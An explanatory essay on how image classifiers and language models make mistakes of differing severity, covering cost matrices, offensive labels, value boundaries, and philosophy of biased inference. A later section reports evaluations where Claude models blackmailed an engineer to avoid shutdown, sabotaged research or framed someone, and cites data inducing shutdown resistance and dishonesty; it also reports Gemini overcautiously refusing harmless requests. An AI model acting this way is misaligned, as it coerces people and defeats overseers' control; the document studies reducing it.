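Karthik and colleagues instead trained with ordinary log loss and applied the expected-cost rule afterwards, using the tree's heights as costs. Suppose a network assigns a picture a 40% probability of showing a bus and a 30% probability of showing each of two terriers. "Bus" is the most probable label, but its expected severity is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. The expected severity of either terrier label is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.5, so a terrier is the better answer.

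This adjustment reduced the average severity over all pictures only marginally. It caused almost no loss of accuracy and greatly improved the order of the lower-ranked answers, which is useful if a program shows its user several suggestions. The effect on the top answer was small because the rule can't change any answer with a probability above 50%, as Karthik and colleagues proved for every possible tree. Suppose the network gives "bus" a probability of 60%, and another label is at distance D from it. Switching to that label adds D to the severity whenever the picture does show a bus, which is 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, switching reduces the severity by at most D. Switching therefore increases the expected severity, however large D is.

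A program has more options if it can answer with a broader category. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) works out the best answers for many tree-based measures when broader categories are allowed. If severity is the number of steps along the tree between the answer and the truth, the best answer is the narrowest category with a probability above 50%. For the picture above, that is "dog", with 60%. The paper found that choosing the right rule matters most when the label is uncertain, for example because the picture is blurred.

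### Newer training methods

Recent methods have largely removed the trade-off between accuracy and average severity, but they reduce severity only modestly. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) represents each picture inside the network as a list of numbers, with one position for every category in the tree, including broad ones such as "animal", so labels that share ancestors share part of their representation. On iNaturalist, average severity fell from 2.23 to 2.06 while accuracy rose from 70.9% to 71.2%. On a collection of aircraft photographs, accuracy rose by about two points but average severity did not change.

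A better network helped more than the tree did. When Sani and Anand switched to a pretrained vision transformer and used ordinary log loss, severity on iNaturalist fell to 1.72 and accuracy rose to 78.4%. Adding their method raised accuracy to 80.8% but left severity almost unchanged at 1.73.

An average can also hide where a method improves. *H²EDL* (2026) reports how often a wrong answer still falls within the correct broader category. When its method misidentified an aircraft, it still chose the correct manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary classifier of about the same accuracy.

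Models that learn from text seem to pick up some of the category tree without being shown it. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) found that CLIP, which learned from captions, made fewer highly severe mistakes on ImageNet than transformers trained only on ImageNet labels. Giving CLIP descriptions of each category that mentioned its place in the tree lowered average severity only from 5.46 to 5.38. Yet CLIP also gave non-human labels to about 14% of Black people's faces in OpenAI's test, so a model can score well on tree distance and still make that mistake.

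*Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) reports that vision-language models often name the right species but put it in the wrong larger group. Training a model to reason through the taxonomy one level at a time made it more consistent, and it outperformed a version ten times its size that lacked this training.

### Asking people which confusions are understandable

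Distances can also come from human ratings. Olmo and colleagues showed 50 people sample pictures from each of ten categories, such as dogs, trucks and ships. The participants rated how reasonable it would be to mistake each category for each of the other nine, from 0 (highly unreasonable) to 4 (highly reasonable). The researchers used the average ratings as weights in the training loss. They compared these with weights from WordNet and from an earlier study in which 2,571 people had labelled the pictures one by one.

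The ratings were cheap to collect, and training on them reduced accuracy only slightly. The ordinary network classified 91.9% of test pictures correctly, compared with 91.2% for the network trained on the 50 people's ratings, 86.0% for the one trained with WordNet weights, and 83.6% for the one trained on picture-by-picture labels.

People then judged 60 of each network's mistakes on a different, harder set of pictures. The ordinary network's mistakes scored 0.74 out of 4 for reasonableness, and the three weighted networks' mistakes scored between 1.73 and 1.80. On ImageNet, WordNet weights raised the score of 50 mistakes from 1.46 to 2.90 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The researchers deliberately picked these mistakes from among the more distant ones, so the results show that weights can make bad mistakes more understandable, but they don't measure how much weights improve a typical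 mistake.

In this experiment, weights from WordNet produced mistakes about as reasonable as those produced by weights from people, which suggests that tree distance is a fair guide to what people find strange. But Olmo and colleagues recognised that a strange mistake can be the safer one. Mistaking a kangaroo for a boy is bizarre, but a self-driving car that does so will stop. It may not stop if it mistakes the kangaroo for a bottle. Their ten categories didn't include people, so the ratings couldn't measure what people thought of labelling a person as an animal.

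### Expert review of ImageNet mistakes

Another way to judge severity is to look at the mistakes themselves. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading network made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. A panel of five reviewers discussed the cases they disagreed on and looked up unfamiliar objects. In one case, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi.

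The panel found that 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes, because the network's answer was correct or debatable or the original label was faulty. Of the other 378, about 41% were major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. The rest were minor, meaning subtler errors that such a person would probably still call wrong. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle was major, and confusing two breeds of large white dog was minor.

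A second, more accurate network made 249 mistakes, of which 36% were major. The difference in shares could easily be due to chance, so there was no good evidence that better networks eliminate the major mistakes first. The reviewers assembled a test from the major mistakes, using 68 pictures that at least three of four strong models had got badly wrong. The best of the other models they tried got 42 right.

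The panel's judgments matched tree distance only loosely. When the right and wrong labels had the same parent in WordNet, the panel attributed 81% of the mistakes to confusion between similar things. When the nearest shared ancestor was two levels higher, it still attributed 54% to the same cause. For example, "goblet" and "vase" are four levels from a shared ancestor, but people can easily see why a network would confuse them.

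Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, built a program to do the panel's work and ran it on 962 models. They sorted most of the thousand categories into 161 groups whose members an untrained person could reasonably confuse. The program checks whether a mistake falls within a group or has another mild explanation, such as an atypical example or an object that usually appears in such scenes. It counts the remaining mistakes as severe failures. Of the 378 mistakes the panel reviewed, the program classified 62 as severe failures and agreed with the panel's explanation for 73% of the others.

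As models became more accurate, the share of their mistakes that were severe failures fell quickly. This seems to contradict Bertinetto and colleagues, who found that average severity hardly changed. Part of the explanation is probably that they counted any answer that differed from ImageNet's label as a mistake. One picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. A model that answers "barn" is right, but by tree distance it has confused an animal with a building. Missing labels like these explained up to 60% of the apparent mistakes in Peychev and colleagues' study, and their share grew as models improved. They could keep average severity high while the real mistakes became milder. The newer study also covered later models and measured severity differently, so faulty labels may not account for the whole difference.

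The labels are even less reliable than the panel's review suggested. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures showed objects from several categories. Using these new labels, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied the 1,892 pictures that 66 classifiers had all got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled and showed a single kind of object. A model's worst-looking mistakes on a standard benchmark may therefore be mostly the benchmark's own errors, so researchers have to look at the pictures before drawing conclusions.

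### The gorilla and the seal

Tree distance gives the wrong severity for the mistake of 2015. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, families into orders and orders into classes. Humans and gorillas share a family, the great apes, so the height of their lowest common ancestor is 2. Humans and seals share only a class, the mammals, so the height is 4. By this measure, calling a person a seal is twice as severe as calling a person a gorilla.

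Training on such a tree could make the insult more likely. With soft labels at the strong setting, the target for every photograph of a person would give "gorilla" about 12 times the share it gives "seal". Allowing broader answers wouldn't help either, because if a network gave a picture a 45% chance of showing a gorilla, 40% a person and 15% a car, the narrowest category above 50% would be "great ape".

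WordNet avoids this result, because its main entry for "person" sits beside "animal" under "organism". But this makes every animal equally distant from a person, so labelling a person "gorilla" counts as no worse than labelling them "seal" or "terrier". Distance in WordNet also doesn't reflect danger. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a driving system, for which mistaking a person for a tree would be much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. By WordNet distance, the lamppost mistake is more severe, because people and trees are both organisms and lampposts are artefacts.

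These failures make sense if tree distance mainly measures how strange a mistake is. Calling a terrier a bus is strange, and the two labels are far apart in almost any sensible tree. Whether a mistake insults or harms someone has little to do with taxonomy. Labeling people as gorillas insults them because it implies that they are close to apes.

A tree can track harm if someone designs it to do so. *H²EDL* gives the example of skin disease, where calling a melanoma benign is far worse than confusing two kinds of mole. If the first split in the tree is between benign and malignant, the dangerous mistake gets the highest severity. But calling a mole a melanoma gets the same severity, though it may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) notes that scores based on the lowest common ancestor are symmetric, so swapping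 the true label and the answer doesn't change the score.

### Whether a tree of human judgments would work

Developers could ask people how bad each mistake is and build a tree from their answers. The tree would have to put "person" far from "gorilla" and fairly close to "seal". But the shape of a tree restricts the distances it can represent. If "person" and "seal" meet at height 3, and "gorilla" joins them only at height 10, then "seal" and "gorilla" also meet at height 10. Calling a gorilla a seal would therefore count as just as bad as calling a person a gorilla, and the same is true of any tree that puts "person" closer to "seal" than to "gorilla".

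Using distances that don't come from a tree would fix that problem, but the distances would still be symmetric. In the earlier cost matrix, the penalty for calling a person a gorilla was 1,000 times the penalty for the reverse, so a program that was 95% sure of "gorilla" did better to answer "person". If both mistakes carried a penalty of 1,000, the program should answer "gorilla", by the same argument that Karthik and colleagues used for trees. That argument requires only that the penalty is the same in both directions and that the distance between two labels is never greater than the total distance through a third. The program could still abstain, but it would then also have to withhold the label "person" unless the chance of a gorilla was below one in 10,000.

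Training also works less well when the tree conflicts with how things look. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the categories in their tree, their methods became much worse at keeping mistakes close to the right label. They concluded that the data may limit how far developers can impose their own relationships between categories. For example, it will be hard to teach a network that people look more like seals than like gorillas.

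Even a full table of human judgments, with a separate entry for each direction of error, would treat "person" as a single category. The label "gorilla" has a history of racist use against Black people, and an average over all photographs of people would understate the severity of applying it to them. Splitting the category by race would require the program to classify people by race before setting the penalty. Applying the highest penalty to everyone is simpler and loses few useful labels, because hardly any photographs of people should be labeled "gorilla".

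For most of the 999,000 entries, a tree may be good enough, since it matters little whether mistaking a teapot for a shovel scores 6 or 7. Developers could fill the table from WordNet and then overwrite the entries for mistakes that people find insulting or dangerous. The table would no longer be a set of distances, so it could override a confident answer where necessary. But they would have to know which entries to change, and the tree doesn't show that entries involving "gorilla" are among them.

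## Reasonable inferences that cross a value boundary

The entries for "gorilla" stand out in a cost table because the label lies at a value boundary, a line between cases that look alike in the data but that people treat as morally different. Every program that learns from examples has to generalize to new cases, and it can generalize across such a boundary while doing exactly what its training rewards. There is a short argument that this is bound to happen sometimes.

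### Why people will forbid some well-supported guesses

The argument has three premises:

1. Any set of data fits many generalisations, which agree about the examples and disagree about new cases.
2. A learning program chooses among them by similarity or simplicity.
3. The moral distinctions people make do not reliably follow either one.

If all three are true, some of the guesses that the data support well will be guesses that people forbid.

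Many generalisations can fit the same data. Suppose a program describes things by ten yes-or-no features, which allows 1,024 kinds of thing, and a category is any set of these kinds. If people have correctly labelled 1,000 of the kinds as inside or outside a category, the other 24 can each go either way, so 2²⁴ categories, or about 16.8 million, fit every label. Exactly half of these categories include any given unlabelled kind, so the labels alone give no reason to prefer one answer. This example has only ten features, whereas a photograph contains millions of numbers.

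Current models are trained on so much data that common cases are rarely new to them, but moral distinctions often matter most in rare cases, and some cases could not have appeared in any earlier data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, discussed one of these in 2008. Before hospitals had machines to keep a body breathing, anyone whose brain was destroyed soon stopped breathing too, so every past case fitted both "a living person breathes" and "a living person has a working brain". Once machines could keep a body breathing after the brain was destroyed, people who had always agreed about who was alive began to disagree, and more examples of old cases would not have settled the matter.

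In the podcast interview *AXRP: Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the AI safety researcher says "model splintering" happens when the concepts people used to define a goal stop working. He compares it to the end of the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. Some of their earlier results were still useful, but physicists had to find a new framework and carry those results over into it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses its title phrase for the ability to extend a concept safely from the context that defined it to a more general one.

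The poor results that Bertinetto and colleagues got from a shuffled tree give the claim about similarity some experimental support. But a network learns which things to treat as alike. When someone calls a person a "gorilla", a model trained on text may treat the word as closer to other slurs than to "chimpanzee". So the claim is false if it means that programs respond only to looks. It is more plausible if similarity includes whatever goes together in the data, such as words from the same period or opinions that the same people tend to hold. Those patterns can also differ from what people permit.

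Yudkowsky illustrates the claim about moral distinctions with two poisons. One destroys a kidney, and the other destroys most of the brain but leaves a body that a hospital can keep breathing. Most people would call only the second fatal. Someone who just wanted to predict organ damage would have no reason to separate the two poisons this way. People do so because they care far more about brains than kidneys. Yudkowsky calls a category whose boundaries depend on what people value an "unnatural category".

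If these distinctions are so irregular, it is harder to explain how children learn them from relatively few examples. Children probably manage it partly because they share the feelings of the people who teach them, and because adults give explanations as well as examples. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Racist And Malevolent?*, Chopra describes how people learn which animal comparisons are acceptable through a "slow and imperfect" education in history and culture. Comparing a Black sprinter to a thoroughbred horse would now be offensive, but Chopra notes that it would have passed as normal in many settings of the last century. This change in what is acceptable did not come from any change in how sprinters or horses look.

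Many moral distinctions match visible ones; an injured person, for example, usually looks injured. The argument holds as long as some don't, so it can't be used to predict how many forbidden guesses a program will make.

A program could try to avoid such errors by abstaining whenever a case is unlike its training examples. This would help with photographs of strange objects, but a case can look ordinary and still be morally unusual. Testing can also miss important cases. Yudkowsky imagines people who teach a program to tell paperclips from near misses such as staples, and find that it sorts new examples just as they would. If they never thought of paperclips the size of a molecule, they won't have tested any, and the program may count them as paperclips even though its makers, if asked, would have said no.

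### The gates of Dachau

In May 2015, a few weeks before Alciné found the folder in Google Photos, the photo site Flickr introduced software that tagged pictures automatically. CNNMoney (2015) reports that the software gave a black-and-white photograph of London's Tower Bridge the tags "architecture", "outdoor", "city", "monochrome" and "skyline", which are all correct. It also tagged photographs of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym". One of those photographs showed the gates of Dachau, according to *Flickr's auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes* (Griffin, 2015).

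The software had applied a playground equipment tag, "jungle gym", to the entrance of a camp, probably because a metal-barred gate photographed outdoors resembles a climbing frame and people post far more pictures of playgrounds than of camps. Suppose that of 1,000 outdoor pictures with a similar pattern of bars, 600 show climbing frames, 399 show ordinary gates and fences, and one shows a camp. "Jungle gym" is then the most probable tag for each picture. A program that withheld the tag from all of them to avoid mislabeling the camp would lose 600 correct tags.

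The boundary here is between a place where children play and a place where the Nazis imprisoned and murdered people. Dachau is the second kind of place because of what happened there, which a picture of the gate doesn't show. A photo of a replica built for a film could have the same pixel values.

Flickr's repairs illustrate how hard it is to teach such a boundary by example. By 21 May the company had corrected "ape" and "animal" tags on two portraits, one of a Black man and one of a white woman in face paint, but CNNMoney found that the tags on photos of the camps remained. Flickr said its software would learn from users who deleted wrong tags. Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* reports that the company also removed some tags from the software's vocabulary, as Google later did with "gorilla".

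Deleting a tag gives the software one more example, which also fits many generalisations. The software could learn that this gate is not a jungle gym, or that no black-and-white picture of bars shows one, without learning anything about atrocities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WBEZ that people would have to tell the machine why particular mistakes are wrong, and that it would need "thousands or millions of examples" to cover all the types of error. There may not be thousands of sites to photograph for some kinds of atrocity.

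### Varied faces in Nazi uniforms

In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini chatbot feature that created images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reports that users were outraged by the chatbot's images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by its apparent refusal to create images of white people.

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or a person walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

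At least two rules fit the cases Google had in mind. One is to vary ethnicity whenever the request doesn't mention it. The other is the same, except that it doesn't vary ethnicity when the setting implies it. Under both rules, footballers and dog walkers vary in ethnicity, and a user who asks for a Black teacher gets one. Only the first rule would vary the ethnicity of a Nazi soldier, which the setting implies but the request doesn't mention. The first rule is simpler and would be right for most requests.

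The images of Vikings and Nazi soldiers were inaccurate in the same way, but people can take a Black Viking as a harmless fantasy. Nazi Germany persecuted and killed people because of their race, so a picture of members of a persecuted group in its uniform misrepresents who did this to whom. The same kind of factual error can therefore fall on either side of the value boundary, much as labeling a person "gorilla" is a worse error than labeling them "seal".

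Raghavan doesn't explain whether the tuning changed the model itself or the instructions it received, so engineers may have written a rule too broadly, with no statistical learning involved. The gap between the examples and the rule is the same either way. Google was also trying to respect a value, which shows that a system's makers can add a moral aim and still fail to specify where it stops.

Raghavan writes that over time the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. A program can apply a prohibition too broadly as easily as a permission, and users were also offended when the model refused to show white people.

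### Outdated names for birds

Late in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) on outdated names for birds, language models began to answer other questions as if they were in the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* as one of a few dozen known cases in which training data changed a model's behaviour far outside the data's subject.

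The training examples concerned only birds, but the models responded on every other subject as if it were the nineteenth century. The speaker in the examples could be a person of today who uses old names for birds, or a person from the nineteenth century. A language model's training data contains many texts by nineteenth-century people, who also wrote about politics, medicine and travel, but few by modern people who use old bird names. If old bird names appear mostly in old texts, the evidence favors guessing that the rest of the conversation also belongs to the nineteenth century.

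People would draw the boundary between using a period's words and sharing its outlook. This boundary isn't always a moral one. A model that gets the year wrong has made a factual mistake, which users may find funny. But a nineteenth-century speaker could also be expected to hold nineteenth-century views on women and race, and a model that extended the pattern to those subjects would say things that people today condemn. Other cases are clearly moral. Ye and colleagues describe how fine-tuning on insecure computer code made models misbehave broadly, and how training data on business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

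It is easier to see why the data support the extension when the topic is political opinion. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions whose answers leaned left or right, and it then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Data on musical taste, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect. People's views on taxes tend to correlate with their other political views, so a good predictor would make the same guess about an unknown author. But a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to answer finance questions has not asked for it to express partisan views on other subjects.

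Ye and colleagues tested whether people can predict such extensions. They used automated searches to produce 6,575 sets of training data that read like ordinary examples but led to behaviour such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. In a test with 64 sets, machine-learning researchers had to predict a behaviour that the data would cause. They were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%. The 64 sets ranged from obvious to surprising by design, so these figures don't apply to ordinary training data. But the gap between the researchers and the model suggests that the data does support the extensions, in a way that a good predictor can detect and most experts miss.

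If the extensions follow regular patterns, developers might be able to control them. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports such patterns in some cases. For example, after models were trained on medical questions, their rate of unsafe answers to those questions predicted their rate on questions about do-it-yourself repairs. On a suitable scale, the results for models of different families and sizes fell close to a single line, which accounted for 97% of the variation. Developers could therefore measure the slope on a small model and use it to make predictions for a large one.

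But each pair of subjects has its own slope, so someone has to suspect a connection before they can measure it. A developer who trains a model on birds has little reason to test its answers about the telegraph. The effect also depends on earlier training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found in its experiments that when one round of fine-tuning had changed a model's usual character, what the model learned in a second round spread more widely. The same examples may therefore be harmless for one model and have side effects in another.

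### Social meaning in pictures and in text

Chopra concluded from the 2015 error that Google's training data were not rich enough, because the meaning of an animal comparison comes from its history. The point holds for labelled photographs. Two worlds could have the same pictures of people and gorillas, with the same correct labels, even if history had made "gorilla" a racist insult in only one of them. The two training sets would be identical, so no program could work out from them which world it was in. More pictures of dark-skinned people would make the mistake rarer but would provide no information that it is worse than other mistakes.

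Text is different, because people in the two worlds would write different things. In ours they have written histories of slavery, accounts of racist abuse and news reports about Google Photos. Current chatbots asked about the label can usually explain why it is degrading and why "seal" is less so. The language models that rated faulty picture descriptions also scored gender mistakes lowest, as students did. So Chopra was right that the data in 2015 were too poor, but the further prediction that robots would have to live among us for longer has held up less well, because models seem to learn a good deal of social meaning from text.

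A model may recognize a value boundary and still cross it. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, but it still gave non-human labels to many Black people's faces. It couldn't reason about a label before choosing it, so models that can reason provide a better test. Anthropic gave its models fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical response in which the model acknowledges that using the engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then decides that the stakes justify it.

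### Training on reasons instead of cases

If many generalisations fit the same examples, a trainer can narrow the choice by adding the reason for each example. A model that has only seen refusals to blackmail an engineer might learn to refuse only in offices, only with engineers, or only when an email mentions an affair. The explanation that coercing people is wrong doesn't fit any of these narrower rules.

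Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in such dilemmas. In three tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average share of trials in which it did so.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
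| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more text | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training the assistant on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Training it on answers that made equally good choices but also discussed ethics and values removed most of it.

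The advice data were the least like the tests. The assistant in these data helped users think through situations such as being able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. Training on these data still matched the best result from the dilemmas with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model did better than the others on a broader assessment of its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the tests improved results on the tests but not on separate audits, so such training could hide a remaining problem.

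These experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. The advice data differed from the dilemmas in subject and in who had to make the decision. The quality of the advice data also depended heavily on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. This step may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on two sizes of model.

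Even so, the results suggest that Bengio's estimate is too pessimistic for models that already understand text. Three million tokens is about two million words, or a shelf of novels. An explanation can replace many examples when the model already has the concepts the explanation uses. An ordinary photo classifier can't learn from an explanation, so its developers still need examples, penalties for particular errors, or a shorter list of labels.

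In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on the bird names had the opposite effect, spreading from a narrow subject to almost everything. The advice data show that developers can influence how broadly training generalizes, but they don't yet have a reliable way to control it.

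### Taking a member for an attendant

Some value boundaries concern the evidence people use to judge one another. In 1995, the day before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member. A white woman handed Franklin, who was Black, her coat check and told him to bring her coat.

Tamar Szabó Gendler (2011) discusses the incident in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias*. It is philosophically awkward because the woman may have relied on something true. If most of the Black men in the club worked there, a man's race was evidence that he was an attendant. Suppose the building held 40 Black men that evening, 36 attendants and 4 members or guests. If she knew only that a man was one of the 40, she should have put the chance that he was an attendant at 90%.

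However, she could also see that Franklin was not wearing a uniform, and he later recalled that all the attendants were. Even if one attendant in a hundred went without a uniform, the odds that he was an attendant would fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 100, a chance of about 8%. The woman's guess was therefore statistically poor as well as insulting. She let a group statistic override better evidence about the man in front of her, which a better predictor would not have done.

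The harder case is a club without uniforms, where the 90% estimate is correct. Gendler argues that people who reject racism but live in a society structured by race face an unwelcome choice. They can avoid learning certain facts about groups, and so know less than they could, or learn them and then work to control the associations that come to mind.

The makers of a program face a similar choice, although controlling associations doesn't tire a program as it can a person. They can withhold information about race and accept less accurate predictions, or include it and restrict how the program uses it. Withholding it may not work, because other data, such as an address, often reveals much of the same information.

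### Forbidden base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a group. In the imaginary club, for example, 90% of the Black men are attendants. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone uses a base rate connected with race.

Participants read about an insurance company that could charge more in higher-risk neighbourhoods. Some learned only about the risk, while others also learned that the high-risk neighbourhoods were mostly Black. People with strong egalitarian views on race were the least willing to use the statistics once race was involved, and the angriest at those who did. In another experiment, some participants used the statistics before learning about the connection with race. The egalitarians among them then tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded.

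Adding race did not make the risk figures less accurate as predictions, so a purely statistical standard would treat both versions of the story alike. Participants who rejected the higher premiums could have doubted the figures or suspected that past discrimination explained them. But doubt about accuracy doesn't easily explain why people who had used the figures in good faith felt a need to make amends. They seem to have thought that a decent person wouldn't make the inference at all.

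The experiments also show that people disagree about where the boundary lies, depending on their views about racial equality. They don't establish whether the egalitarians were right. Higher premiums would have charged careful homeowners for the average risk of their neighbours, while lower ones would have passed part of the cost to customers elsewhere. Insurers routinely accept the first kind of unfairness, for example by charging young drivers more, and many people who object to it when it involves race don't object when it involves age.

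### Whether moral stakes change what one may believe

Most people agree that the woman at the club should not have ordered Franklin to fetch her coat. Philosophers disagree about whether, in the version without uniforms, she would also do wrong merely by believing he was an attendant.

One answer is that morality governs only what she does. She may be 90% confident that he is staff, but before she speaks she should consider how insulting a mistake would be. Under the expected-cost rule, if insulting a guest is 1,000 times as bad as walking to the cloakroom herself, she should ask only when the chance that he is a guest is below one in a thousand. Her estimate is 10%, far above that threshold, so she should not ask. A photo service would work the same way if it separated perceiving from deciding, as Russell does.

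According to moral encroachment, the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence a person needs to be justified in holding it. A belief that would wrong someone if it were false requires stronger evidence than a harmless one. The view builds on the fact that people often believe things outright without being certain. The evidence itself doesn't determine whether 90% or 99% is enough for outright belief, so something else has to set the standard, and the risk of wronging someone is a candidate. Sarah Moss gives a different argument in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), which is that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person in front of them may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. Someone who takes that possibility seriously can't claim to know that the generalisation holds for this person.

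Opponents reply that harm is not evidence about the facts. Georgi Gardiner (2018), in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, considers someone who believes that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most of the women there are. Gardiner argues that we can explain what is morally troubling about such a belief without changing the standards of evidence, by looking at the wider understanding of the world it belongs to. A person who relies on this statistic may be ignoring other evidence, as the woman at the Cosmos Club ignored the uniforms.

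Some practical cases count against letting moral concern rule out group statistics altogether. Sickle cell disease is much more common among people with ancestors from sub-Saharan Africa than from northern Europe, and a doctor who ignored this could miss the diagnosis. A defender of moral encroachment can respond that the stakes favour the belief here, because ignoring the statistic would harm the patient. That response is reasonable, but it makes moral encroachment hard to distinguish from the view that the stakes affect only the doctor's decision to order a test.

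Part of this disagreement disappears for a program. A classifier's stored probability of 90% isn't a conclusion until a further rule turns it into an answer. Both sides can agree to make that rule stricter when a mistake would be insulting. They may still disagree about a company that records each customer as "probably poor" or "probably dishonest" but never shows anyone the label.

### When the guess is right

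In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Rima Basu (2019) considers someone who infers from a person's race that the person tips badly. This belief seems to wrong the person, and Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even when it is true and the evidence supports it.

Similarly, suppose the woman in the club without uniforms had asked another Black man in a dinner jacket for her coat, one who did work in the cloakroom. He would have fetched it, and nobody would have told the story afterwards. But if he learned that she had picked him out by his race, he could reasonably object that she would have treated any Black guest the same way. On another evening she would have insulted Franklin by following the same rule, and she avoided that only by luck.

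The view that only mistakes matter can explain part of this. A rule that picks out people by race will eventually make insulting mistakes, so people may object to a correct guess as a sign of mistakes to come. If that were the whole explanation, the objection should fade as the rule became more accurate. It seems to fade for some guesses. Few people would mind if a system that was never wrong looked at visitors' faces to offer each the right language, though some would find it creepy. But the objection to a shop that follows Black customers around would remain, because the practice would degrade them even if the guards caught a thief every time.

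The photo labels and Gemini's pictures, by contrast, are objectionable in themselves. Calling Alciné's friend a gorilla is insulting because the label is false of any person and has a racist history. "Jungle gym" also misdescribes the gates of Dachau. The tags "outdoor" and "architecture" would be true, though a survivor might still find them callous because of what they leave out, not how the software chose them. Gemini's soldiers were historically inaccurate, no matter how well the rule behind them worked for footballers. People can object to all these answers without knowing how the program produced them, whereas objecting to the guess about the coat requires knowing why she chose him.

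A cost matrix can't represent this second kind of wrong. Each entry depends only on the answer and the truth, so correctly labelling someone "attendant" has the same cost whether the program relied on a uniform or on skin colour. Raising that cost would also penalize the program for using the uniform. Developers would need a separate restriction on the evidence behind an answer.

Auditors can check for some violations by changing one feature and keeping the rest, as AlgorithmWatch did when it darkened the skin of cartoon characters and found that the labels changed. If a portrait is tagged "waiter" only when the skin is dark, the tag depends on race, even if the man in the original photograph is a waiter. The test doesn't show whether relying on race is wrong in a given case. A program that looks for skin cancer should take skin colour into account, because a tumour can look different on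 dark skin. Ignoring that difference in order to treat patients equally could cause the program to miss cancer in those with dark skin.

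## Turning human judgments into numerical weights

Suppose raters have sorted mistakes into four levels of severity, from 1 for trivial to 4 for outrageous, and two models take the same test. Model A makes 100 mistakes, all at level 1. Model B makes 40 at level 1 and 5 at level 4. If each mistake's weight is its level, A scores 100 and B scores 60, so B does better. If the weights for the four levels are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, A still scores 100 but B scores 5,040, so A does better.

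Both sets of weights are consistent with the raters' order. The raters said that a level-4 mistake is worse than a level-1 mistake, but they didn't say how many level-1 mistakes would be equally bad. If a level-1 mistake counts as 1 and a level-4 mistake as w, B scores 40 + 5w, which equals A's 100 when w is 12. Anyone who thinks one outrageous mistake is worse than 12 trivial ones should therefore prefer A.

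The order of the severity levels is sometimes enough to compare two models without choosing weights. If one model makes no more mistakes than the other in total, at level 2 or above, at level 3 or above, and at level 4, it will score at least as well under any weights that rise with severity. Here B makes fewer mistakes in total but more at level 4, so the choice depends on the weights.

The weights also need a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to each of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 keeps the differences between levels the same, but A then scores 10,100 and B 9,540, so B wins again. Statisticians call a scale ordinal if it gives only an order, interval if it also gives differences, and ratio if it also has a true zero, so that one thing can be twice another. Severity weights have to form a ratio scale on which a correct answer is zero, but the unit doesn't matter, as with a cost matrix.

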